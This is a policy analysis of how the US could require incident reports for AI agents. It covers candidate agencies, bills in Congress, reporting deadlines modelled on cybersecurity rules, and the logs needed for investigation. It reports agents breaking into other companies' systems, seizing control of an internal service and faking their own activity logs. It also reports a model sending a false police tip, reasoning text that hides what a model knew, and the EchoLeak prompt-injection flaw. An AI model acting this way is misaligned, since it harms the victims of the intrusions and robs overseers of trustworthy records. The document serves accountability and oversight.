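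Croxton and colleagues rejected CISA because they saw no reason to think it could handle discrimination by algorithms or help with biological weapons. That objection is weaker for AI agents, whose best-known incidents of 2026 were computer break-ins of the kind CISA handles every day. But CISA would have been an odd place to send a report about visa forms or a false police tip.

*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers an August report that urged the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure and give CISA a larger role as the lead agency. The designation might eventually bring AI companies under the existing cyber incident law, but that law would not cover an agent's misconduct outside computer security.

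The NSA can analyse sophisticated break-ins, and its Super Intelligence Security Center helped write the October guidance (NSA, 2026). But it is a poor place for a national collection of reports, because the reports are pooled to share their lessons and an intelligence agency classifies much of what it learns. Many companies also have foreign customers who would not want their data to reach the NSA.

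Another option is to give a single agency every power it might need. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) of the safety research organisation Apollo Research proposes that developers notify an agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate containment, examine the model and require every relevant company to strengthen its safeguards. Ortega models the proposal on incident regimes in nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

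Reporting to the office that can order changes would be faster, since nobody would have to ask who was in charge. But engineers would probably be less candid with an office that could order expensive changes. Ortega limits the regime to the most extreme threats to national security, where giving up some candour for speed is easier to defend. The proposal also covers only systems that companies have released to the public, so it would not have covered the unreleased models that broke out in 2026.

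CAISSI looks like the best choice for the central office. Its staff know how the models behave, and companies have less to fear from reporting to it. CISA's operations centre could answer urgent reports at night and receive copies of any reports that involved a security breach. A separate office in the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, could penalise companies that fail to report. However, companies may doubt that this office and CAISSI are really separate, because both would answer to the same cabinet secretary. Congress could reduce that risk with a law limiting what CAISSI may pass on.

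The centre would also need a permanent legal mandate. It opened as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice since, which suggests it is vulnerable to changes in policy. It would need more money too. Croxton and colleagues estimated that a voluntary hub would cost $10–25 million a year. A compulsory system would probably cost more, since they cite $73.9 million in 2024 funding for CISA's compulsory programme under the cyber incident law.

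A new independent body might be better in the long run. Wei and Heim describe how companies cooperate with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, because taking part gives them access to information. But a new body would need a law, a budget and staff before it could handle any reports. Congress could start with CAISI and move the office to an independent body later, provided the reporting form and case numbers stayed the same.

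### The White House's process

The White House has started building its own process. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly, as Hoefer recounts. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

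The task force assigned the reporting process to Emil Michael, Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering and one of its four leaders, at its first formal meeting on 15 October. Stan reports that the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and other problems. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The demand for disclosure therefore depends on political pressure, much like the accord that AI chief executives signed with President Trump in September, which he called "morally binding".

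The task force adopted its charter at the same meeting, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability" among other risks.

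The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their guidance. Its last stage covers coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer writes that the guidance creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to all three agencies. Michael's process could add a fourth channel. A developer that wanted to cooperate might not know which agency to tell first, or whether a report to one would count as a report to all.

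The May workshop slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) define incident reporting as formal notification to a designated government body, and information sharing as a continuing exchange between companies, researchers, governments and civil society. SAFE, the industry's proposed exchange, is mainly information sharing. By the slides' definition of incident reporting, the United States still lacks a federal system for reporting AI incidents because it has not designated one body to receive the reports.

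Michael's office belongs to a department that can respond quickly to an attack and has many staff with security clearances. But the department also buys AI and wants to use more of it, so a supplier might fear losing a contract if it reported frankly. The department also has no obvious authority over deployers such as a dental chain or a travel agency. The office's process may work as an early warning system for a few large developers, but it would be a poor basis for a national reporting duty that included deployers.

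CISA's absence from the public discussions about the task force is another weakness. Experts told Cybersecurity Dive that the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Those operators may well be among the victims of a serious agent incident, and CISA is the agency they already know.

### Bills in Congress

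Members of Congress have proposed ways to collect AI incident reports since at least 2024. Robusto lists the Secure AI Act, which would have created a public database of safety and security incidents, and a narrower bill that would only have ordered a study of such a database. A House committee approved the narrower bill in September 2024, but neither bill became law.

The closest current proposal to a federal reporting duty is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 25 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days of discovering them. The department would report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders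 and committee chairs within 48 hours. It would also decide which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts.

Moran's bill has two clear strengths. It names one recipient, and Commerce could give the work to CAISSI without creating a new agency. It also covers dangerous capabilities, so a developer might have to report that a model could break out before it did. Its main fault is that it binds only developers, so the software company in the hypothetical dental case would not have to report. Companies could also use the consultation to argue for high thresholds, which could make a broad duty as narrow as California's. On the opposite worry, that the rules will burden industry, PYMNTS quotes the sponsor as saying that consultation should keep the framework technically realistic and avoid unnecessary costs.

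The Stop Rogue AI Act deals more with tracing agents than with reporting them. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced it on 3 September. According to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), the bill would give NIST a year to write standards for deploying agents securely. The standards would cover tamper-proof logs and a continuous inventory of every agent an organisation runs. CISA would help federal civilian agencies apply them. They would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push federal contractors to meet them.

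None of those provisions requires anyone to report an incident. The bill would still help a reporting system, because a company cannot report on agents it doesn't know it has, and good logs would let the four firms in the dental case match their accounts. Several technology companies support the bill, including Palo Alto Networks and GoDaddy. It is easier to support because its standards are voluntary, but that means the careless deployers who most need logs can ignore them. Sabin noted in September that AI bills had made little progress in the current Congress.

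A House Armed Services subcommittee proposed an AI incident reporting programme for the military on 27 May, in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026), the Department of Defense would appoint an official to collect, track and analyse reports and make sure the problems were fixed. Reports would cover unintended harm from an AI system, whether actual or foreseeable, as well as any system that went beyond its approved limits or whose performance dropped markedly. Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors at any level could make protected disclosures.

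Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises contractors, objects that the definitions are "incredibly broad" and that companies may hesitate to show the department unfinished models. The draft's legal protection is also weak. A person who reports in good faith would not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", which may leave the department free to act on what it then finds. Even so, the programme could be a useful trial of reporting along a supply chain, since it would reach subcontractors that state laws do not cover. The proposal was still a subcommittee's draft in May, and the full committee was due to take up the defence bill on 4 June.

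In November, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which is unrelated to the industry's SAFE exchange. Johnson reports that it would require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks and disclose how they use AI to do research autonomously, with civil penalties for violations. It would also set up channels for companies to work with the government and outside researchers on safety and security. Those channels could include incident reports, but later drafting would have to settle who receives the reports and what triggers them.

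Other proposals would involve more agencies. Sabin mentions a Senate bill under which the Federal Trade Commission would create independent bodies to vet agent vendors, and a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. If Congress passed several of these proposals without coordinating them, companies could face the same scattered reporting at the federal level that they already face in the states.

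The hearing on 2 December showed how far apart the two parties are. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation told the House Oversight Committee that companies should report serious incidents to "any relevant federal regulators", Johnson writes. That would create a duty to report, but without a central office each regulator would see only some of the incidents. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked Congress to "shore up our institutions". That is a fair caution against giving CISA or NIST more work without more staff.

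Republicans asked why existing laws were not enough. Representative Eric Burlison pointed to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and wanted to know where existing laws fell short before he considered new ones. Johnson notes that relying on the act is difficult because it requires specific intent to access a computer without authorisation, and in many of the agent cases no human asked for a break-in. Neil Chilson suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could pursue AI companies for deceptive trade practices, though the agency would first have to learn of the incidents.

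House Democrats promised investigations and new rules starting in January. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The task force's 120-day period ends less than six weeks later, so the White House may well choose which office receives the reports before Congress does.

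## Setting deadlines: lessons from cybersecurity rules

Representative Moran's bill would give developers seven days to report an incident. California gives them 15 days, while New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours. These figures are hard to compare because the laws don't all count from the same event. Lawmakers have to decide how much time to allow, which event starts the clock, and what a company must do after its first report, which will usually be incomplete.

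### What starts the clock

The reporting deadline could be counted from the date of the incident. That date is hard to manipulate, but the deadline may pass before the company discovers the incident. A company that found a three-month-old break-in in its logs would have to admit to a late report as well as the break-in, which gives companies a good reason not to search their logs. Anthropic found all six of its cases by searching old records, so a law should not discourage such searches.

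Starting the clock at detection is fairer, but a large company rarely detects something all at once. In May, one team at OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages, but the company's incident response leaders did not understand what the messages meant. If only the leaders' knowledge counted, a company could postpone its deadline by keeping them uninformed. Starting at detection also favours companies that monitor their agents poorly, because they detect fewer incidents and so have fewer deadlines to meet.

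The clock could instead start when a company reasonably believes that a reportable incident has happened, or when it formally decides that one has. American cybersecurity rules use both, and the choice can change a deadline by weeks.

### CIRCIA's 72 hours

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks had shown how little the government learnt from voluntary reports. Under the law, a covered organisation must report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA may not set a shorter deadline for incident reports.

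A reasonable belief is more than a suspicion but less than proof. In its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), CISA said a company may need to rule out harmless causes before forming this belief, but that in most cases this should take "hours, not days". It added that technical experts should normally reach the belief without waiting for executives. Some commenters wanted the reporting period to start only once a company had confirmed the incident. CISA disagreed, partly because Congress could have written that requirement into the law but did not.

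This interpretation stops a company from delaying its deadline until the next board meeting. An engineer could still put off the analysis that would turn a suspicion into a belief, so the proposed rule also requires companies to begin that analysis as soon as reasonably practicable.

The deadline for reporting a ransom payment is simpler. It runs from when the money leaves the company, because the company knows that date but may not know when the criminals receive the money. An AI law should likewise count its deadline from an event the reporting company can observe and date.

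Companies can meet the 72-hour deadline without a full explanation. If they don't yet know which weakness the attacker used, they can answer "unknown at this time" in good faith. They must then send important new information promptly until they tell CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. A new consequence for the victim would require an update, but a small change in the number of affected machines would not. A company can use an update to withdraw its report if the incident turns out not to qualify, which makes it less risky to report early.

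CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organisations and produce 210,525 reports by 2033. It put the cost at $2.6 billion over 11 years, or over $12,000 per report, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion. Filing reports would be industry's third-largest cost, after reading the rule and preserving records. A covered company has to learn the rule even if it never has an incident, which is a strong reason to let a dental practice meet its duty by writing to its software supplier, as the previous section suggested.

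CISA's final rule is more than a year late. The agency missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and it was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The text is not public, so companies don't know how much CISA has changed it (the law firm Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*).

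CIRCIA's duties take effect only on dates that the final rule sets. More than four and a half years after Congress acted, no company has had to file a report under the law, so nobody can measure whether it works. The delay is already longer than the two or three years that Representative Burlison worried rules could take to write. Congress could avoid this problem by putting a simple reporting deadline in the AI law itself, with a fixed starting date, and letting the agency refine it later. The first definitions would be cruder, but companies would start reporting sooner.

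### Clocks that start with a decision

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires public companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that companies must make this decision promptly. But the rule sets no number of days for it. A company could take three weeks to decide, file four business days later and argue that it was on time.

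The rule also led some companies to use the mandatory section of the form before they had decided whether an incident was material, which could confuse investors. In May 2024, SEC staff told them to use a voluntary section instead. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents since April 2024. Of these, 26 used the voluntary section and 15 the mandatory one, so anyone who looked only at mandatory filings would have missed nearly two-thirds of the companies.

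If a company files voluntarily and later decides that the incident is material, it then has four business days to make the mandatory filing, as Loeb & Loeb note. Early disclosures can also change quickly. River Financial filed one on 25 June 2026 and amended it three times in the next five weeks, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to the SEC's form. An early report ought to improve, so amendments are not necessarily a sign of failure. Greenberg Traurig found that recent filings gave more detail about affected systems and stolen data than earlier ones. However, counts and descriptions of filings cannot show whether the rule made investors better informed or companies more secure.

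Public disclosure can also give criminals leverage. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the attack, although the disclosure rule had not yet taken effect. Gharia (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* that five financial trade associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to rescind the requirement or narrow it considerably. Much of the trouble comes from publishing an account while the company is still investigating, which a central office for AI could avoid by keeping first reports confidential.

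A 2021 rule from three federal banking regulators requires a bank to notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer incident has seriously disrupted its operations, or is reasonably likely to. The regulators first proposed starting the 36 hours when a bank believed in good faith that such an incident had occurred, but they changed this after commenters called the standard too subjective. The bank can give notice by phone or email, and there is no set form. The rule also requires companies that supply banks to warn them as soon as possible about serious disruptions lasting four hours or more. A similar duty would suit AI agents, because a software supplier often sees a fault before its customers do.

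Federal civilian agencies have the shortest deadline. Under CISA's guidelines, an agency must report an incident within one hour of its main security team identifying it. The first report gives the agency's best estimates, which it updates later. CISA moved the analysis of causes to the end of the process to speed up the first report. A very short deadline is workable if the first report is also very short, but having to explain the cause as well would distract the people containing the incident.

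| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, incidents (not yet in force) | Covered organisation that suffers the incident | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | CISA |
| CIRCIA, ransoms (not yet in force) | Covered organisation that pays | Payment | 24 hours | CISA |
| SEC rule | Public company | Decision that the incident is material | 4 business days | The public |
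| Banking rule | Bank | Determination that the incident qualifies | 36 hours | The bank's federal regulator |
| Defence contract clause | Defence contractor | Discovery of a possible incident | 72 hours | Department of War |
| Federal agency guidelines | Civilian agency | Identification by its main security team | 1 hour | CISA |

### One incident, several reports

CISA counted more than three dozen federal cyber reporting requirements in 2024, and every state has its own data breach law. The dental insurer in the previous section, which lost 4,000 patient records to a clinic chain's agent, could have to report to CISA, the federal health department, several states and its patients. If it were a public company and the loss were material, it would also have to tell investors. The few people trying to find out what the agent took could also have to meet a different deadline for each report.

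Two rules that both allow 72 hours can still set different deadlines if their thresholds for reporting differ. Defence contractors must report an incident that "may have" occurred, which is a lower threshold than CIRCIA's reasonable belief, according to a commentary on JD Supra. A contractor could therefore owe the Department of War a report on Monday and CISA one on Wednesday. About 72,000 defence contractors would fall under both rules, according to Poireault. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that other federal contractors that handle sensitive data will soon have a 72-hour duty as well.

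Congress anticipated this problem and used CIRCIA to create a council of federal agencies to align their requirements. The Department of Homeland Security has also drawn up a model form. A company that sends another agency substantially similar information within a similar time does not have to report again to CISA, but only if CISA and the other agency have signed an agreement and set up a way to share reports. Otherwise, the company has to file twice.

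National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Companies have not yet seen the benefit. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) reports that a panel convened by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, heard that one incident at a utility could still require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident.

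An AI law could include the exemption from the start. If a company's report to the central office contained the information CISA needed, it would also count as a CIRCIA report, and the office would have to forward it to CISA within 24 hours. CIRCIA already gives CISA 24 hours to pass reports to other agencies.

### When an agent breaks into another company

CIRCIA requires the organisation that "experiences" an incident, usually the victim, to report it. If the proposed rule had been in force in July 2026, Hugging Face might have had to report the break-in by OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI would not have. Hugging Face's duty would have depended on whether it belonged to a critical infrastructure sector and was too large to count as a small business, or fitted one of several special categories.

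OpenAI might, however, have had to report an earlier event. On 5 July responders found that its agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. A company can be the victim of an intrusion by its own agents. CIRCIA excludes intrusions carried out in good faith at the owner's specific request, such as an ordinary security test, but the exclusion probably would not apply because OpenAI had asked its agents to attack test targets, not its own service. OpenAI would still have had to report the incident only if it was a covered organisation and the incident was "substantial".

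Victims are also the wrong party to rely on for reports when they haven't noticed the intrusion. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached in July had noticed Claude's. Anthropic's message would have given them a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so a covered victim that received it on 27 July would have had until 30 July to report. By then the earliest break-in was at least three months old.

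The SEC's rule covers incidents that endanger a public company's own systems or the information in them. Google's parent company is public, but Gemini's break-ins endangered other companies' systems, so the rule did not require Google to disclose them. A victim that was a public company would have to disclose the break-in only if it was material to investors.

The banking rule comes closest to covering an agent that damages its own deployer, because it doesn't require an attacker. The regulators' examples include a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages. If a bank's agent deleted a live payments database, as Replit's coding agent did to a customer's database, the bank would probably have to report it. An agent that only copied a few hundred rows of data from another bank might not trigger the rule, because it would not have disrupted that bank's operations.

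None of these three rules generally requires a company to report that its agent broke into somebody else's systems. At the White House task force's discussion on 12 November, Emil Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, and the group considered how critical infrastructure providers could report attacks without fear of legal consequences (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). The existing law that protects companies when they share cyber threat information expires on 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

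### Four clocks for one false tip

The false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police falls outside all of these cyber rules, because the model did not break into anything. It is still a useful case for testing clocks. The model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. Suppose a law had required a report within 72 hours. (The five questions proposed earlier would have put the tip in a periodic summary, but assume here that it needed a prompt report.)

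| What starts the clock | When it starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| The model sends the tip | 18 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic detects the tip | 21–30 September | 24 September–3 October |
| Anthropic reasonably believes that the tip qualifies, after a day of analysis | 22 September–1 October | 25 September–4 October |
| Anthropic formally decides that the tip qualifies | Whenever it decides | Three days later |

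Starting the deadline at detection would have brought the report forward by about two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all. Cutting the deadline from 72 hours to 36 would have gained another day and a half. Hoefer writes that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Most of that time passed before the tip was detected.

Only the first clock would have expired in July, but Anthropic could not have met that deadline without knowing about the tip. The threat of a penalty might have led the company to check its test records sooner, which is the best argument for starting a clock with the incident. The same threat, however, would discourage companies from searching for older incidents.

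Starting the deadline at a formal decision gives the company the most freedom. Under the SEC's four-business-day deadline, Anthropic could have decided on Monday 5 October that the tip qualified and waited to report it until Friday 9 October, the day it told the public anyway.

A separate deadline for checking records would have helped more. If Anthropic had been required to review the test run within 14 days, it should have found the tip by 1 August and reported it by 4 August. It might then have restricted its agents' access to live government websites before they filed some of the 19 visa applications in August.

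### A staged schedule

A federal law could combine a deadline for looking with several deadlines for reporting:

1. Within 14 days of a test run that could reach outside systems, the developer or testing firm reviews the records. Deployers review any alerts from their agents within the same period.
2. Within 24 hours of reasonably believing that an agent has entered somebody else's system or put a person in danger, the company warns those affected and phones the central office. It gives only the basic facts and a contact.
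3. Within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an event needs a prompt report, the company sends a first report. It may answer "unknown at this time".
4. After that, the company sends important new information promptly, and otherwise a short update every 30 days until the incident is over.
5. Within 60 days of the first report, the company gives its full account of the cause, unless the office allows more time.
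6. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the company sends its summary of lesser events.

The belief should count as soon as any employee or contractor responsible for monitoring agents forms it. A 72-hour deadline matches CIRCIA and the New York and Illinois laws, so a developer could follow one timetable for all of them. The seven-day deadline in Moran's bill would be too long for New York or Illinois to accept a federal report in place of one required by their own laws. Sixty days for the full account looks realistic, because Anthropic corrected its explanation of the July break-ins 47 days after it found them.

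Under this schedule, Google would have had to report its model's break-ins within days of learning about them. OpenAI's agents took over an internal service on 5 July, and the company's report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The report probably would not have prevented the attack, because officials would have had to understand it and respond almost immediately.

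The 14-day review is the most useful part of the schedule and also the easiest to do badly. Even Anthropic's July search missed a break-in. A less careful company could run a cursory automated scan and declare the review complete, and the office would not know unless it checked the work. Deployers run most agents but would have to review only their alerts, and they could configure their monitoring software to raise fewer.

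Early reports will sometimes be wrong. The office should not publish them as findings or penalise honest mistakes, or companies will wait to report until their lawyers are certain. Giving the 24-hour warning could also take an engineer away from shutting down an agent or changing stolen passwords, so a phone call with a few facts has to be enough.

The central office also needs deadlines. In its guidelines, CISA commits to giving federal agencies a tracking number and a risk rating within an hour of a report. Without similar deadlines, a warning sent to the central office on a Friday night might go unread until Monday. CISA expected about 25,000 CIRCIA reports a year and requested $116 million for the programme, according to SecurityWeek.

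## What a report must contain and what evidence to keep

A company that answers "unknown at this time" in its first report can fill the gap later only if it kept a record of what its agent did, and many companies don't keep one. Amazon Web Services (2026), which rents computing power to other businesses, told NIST's May workshop that its customers lacked the evidence they would need after an AI incident, including logs of prompts, histories of model versions and traces of agents' decisions. Microsoft wrote in 2026 that many response teams were still developing the records that AI incidents call for. Both companies sell logging tools, but Amazon is right that evidence not collected before an incident won't exist afterwards.

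### What an investigator needs

In the dental case, the agent guessed a default password on the clinic's staff page and created its own appointment slot. The request and the final booking both look harmless. Six kinds of record would help an investigator find out what happened in between.

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Prompts and other inputs | Whether the user asked for a break-in or a web page suggested it |
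| Instructions in force | Whether anybody had told the agent to keep off staff pages |
| Reasoning text | What the model wrote about the password before trying it |
| Tool calls and results | Which pages the agent opened, what it typed and what came back |
| Permissions and credentials | Whose login the agent had, and whether it used another |
| Model and software versions | Whether the behaviour began with a recent update |

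The instructions in force include the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the developer or deployer gives the agent before any task. Reasoning text is the intermediate steps that many models write out before they act. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advises companies to keep at least the prompts, the outputs, the tool calls and the agent's searches of stored documents. Those records would cover about half of the items in the table.

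A report also has to describe the event for people who will never see the logs. In 2025 CSET published a list of standard components for mandatory reports, drawing on transport, health care and cybersecurity. The main components are the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. CSET deliberately kept the list general. It also recommended that an independent agency investigate, because a company may not be able to determine some facts when it files. For an agent, most of the difficulty lies in the technical data.

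### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what data to collect about an incident. It draws on human factors research, which treats an accident as the result of a chain of causes, from an organisation's habits to one person's error. For agents, it groups these causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors stay the same wherever the agent works, so one of them can cause many similar incidents. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding (the ordinary software that feeds text to the model and carries out its tool calls). In May 2025, for example, a change to its system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

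Contextual factors are the task, tools and information available in a particular use. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer service agent that normally looks up a caller's past orders. When the order system limits the number of requests, the agent can't see the orders and gives generic advice instead.

Cognitive errors are the last step in the chain before the harm, and they arise from system and contextual factors. An agent can fail at observation, understanding, decision-making or action. A coding assistant that adds payments to a website might overlook a page that already exists (observation), or not realise that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly (understanding). It might build its own card form when the payment company offers a safer one (decision-making), or leave out the code that handles errors (action). Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to sort visible flaws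 in behaviour, and do not assume that agents think as people do.

| Kind of cause | Records that help to test it |
|---|---|
| System factors | System prompts, scaffolding logs, design documents, change logs and the code itself |
| Contextual factors | User prompts, web pages and other outside information, and each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Reasoning text, responses and actions, with times and identifiers |

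The records in the last row help investigators examine all three kinds of cause. The model's exact settings and access to the model also help, and investigators need both to run the task again.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found in 2025, shows how little anyone can establish without these records. It let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could identify a system factor (a weak filter), a contextual factor (the malicious email) and a cognitive factor (Copilot's failure to resist it) from public information. But they could not tell whether Copilot had misidentified the attacker's commands as the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those two faults might need different repairs, and only Microsoft held the logs that could distinguish them.

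### What to send and what to keep

Ezell and colleagues would not send everything to the government. By default, a report would contain:

- the relevant parts of the activity log, with sensitive details removed
- the exact versions of the model and the system, with links to any public documentation
- settings that affect the output, such as the random seed (the number that starts a model's random choices)
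- each tool's name and version, what it let the agent do and what access it required.

The company would keep the rest of the evidence and hand it over if investigators asked. That means the complete inputs and outputs of every component, documents on training, a change log for each version, and the state of each tool before, during and after the event, such as what was in a shopping cart. For severe incidents, investigators might also need access to the model, on the company's premises or through a restricted connection.

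This division suits a 72-hour deadline because a company can assemble the short list quickly. It also means there is less to leak. But the company decides which parts of the log are relevant, so the central office needs a right to see the full record, and a company should have to list in its first report what it has kept.

Pustozerova and colleagues, who focus on hijacked agents, found gaps in this approach and in existing law. Their 17-element list adds a record of everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, the chain of people and agents who passed the task along, and the messages between agents. The memory record matters because an attacker could plant a false note in January that the agent acts on in August, and the August log alone would show the agent following its own notes.

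A company would record both the tools the agent could use and those it did use, and both how much autonomy it was allowed and how much it exercised. If an agent published private data, the remedy may depend on whether a person approved that action first or the agent had standing permission to publish. The record also has to be readable. A log entry that gives the screen position of a click is of little use unless it also identifies the button.

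The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but it does not prescribe fields for tool calls, memory or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues add that a slow attack may go unrecognised for longer than that. They leave open which of their proposed elements a law should require. These elements include authentication tokens, the digital keys that let an agent into a service. Anyone who stole a report containing a working key could use it, so companies should record an identifier for the key and cancel the key itself.

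### Federal guidance on evidence

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence" fifth among its ten voluntary practices, just before shutting down the unwanted activity. But a company should not leave a dangerous agent running to gather more evidence. If it logs continuously, it won't have to choose between stopping the agent and preserving evidence.

Some of the guidance on preparation would also help investigators. If the operator has written down the limits of a task, investigators can compare the agent's conduct with them. If all network traffic passes through a monitored gateway, as the agencies advise, the gateway can provide a record that the agent did not write. But the agencies also favour single-use infrastructure, which a company discards after each task. This could destroy evidence, because discarding the infrastructure also deletes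 its logs unless the company has copied them elsewhere.

There is plenty of federal guidance on digital evidence in general. NIST's *Incident Response* page points to publications on preserving it and on the chain of custody, the record of everyone who has handled an item. There is less guidance on evidence from AI agents. In November NIST published IR 8621, its report on the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. The report lists monitoring and evidence collection as areas for future work, along with an update to SP 800-61, NIST's main guide to responding to cyber incidents. There is therefore no finished federal standard on evidence from agents for Congress to refer to, but it could put a short list of records in the law and let NIST fill in the technical details.

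### The comparison with flight recorders

Airliners carry one recorder for flight data, such as speed and control movements, and another for cockpit sound. Both run on every flight, so recording is already under way before any accident, and both can survive a crash. An equivalent for AI agents would need to keep records that the agent can't alter or delete. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs, so a log that an agent can edit is poor evidence of what the agent did. Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to store the agent's full context in a tamper-proof form.

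Aviation investigators have also lost evidence because a recording was too short. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it recorded over the event because nobody cut its power in time.

The comparison fails in important ways because an agent's behaviour is harder to reproduce than an aircraft's. An aircraft obeys the laws of physics, so engineers can put the recorded data into a simulator and expect much the same result each time. An agent may act differently when given the same prompt again, partly because models generate text with some randomness and partly because websites change. Keeping the random seed and the version helps, but it doesn't restore web pages that have since changed. Investigators can instead run the task many times with one condition changed and count how often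 the behaviour recurs. This gives them a probability, which is weaker evidence than a reconstruction but still useful.

Reasoning text is also less reliable than an instrument reading. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. They also cite a finding by OpenAI researchers that penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. Investigators should treat the text as they would a pilot's account of a crash, as valuable testimony to check against other evidence. For example, Claude Mythos 5 hardly ever wrote during its break-in that the systems were real, despite strong evidence that they were, so anyone who relied on its reasoning text would have concluded that it believed it was in a simulation.

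Keeping an agent's logs also raises privacy concerns, because they may contain the medical appointments, bank statements and passwords of people who did not agree to take part in an investigation. Federal law bars the National Transportation Safety Board from releasing cockpit audio to the public, even though it records a flight crew at work.

### How long to keep logs, and how to protect them

AI companies delete many customer records quickly. As of 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. OpenAI's default for developers who connect to its models is also 30 days, according to Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026). Both companies offer approved customers terms under which they normally store nothing.

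Keeping logs for thirty days would not have been enough in 2026. Among the incidents whose discovery by the developer can be at least roughly dated, only OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was discovered within thirty days. Anthropic took at least six months to find its January break-in, so even six months of logs might have been too few. These incidents happened during the companies' own tests, which they could record without intruding on customers, but there is no reason to think that a business such as a dental chain would notice a break-in faster than Anthropic did.

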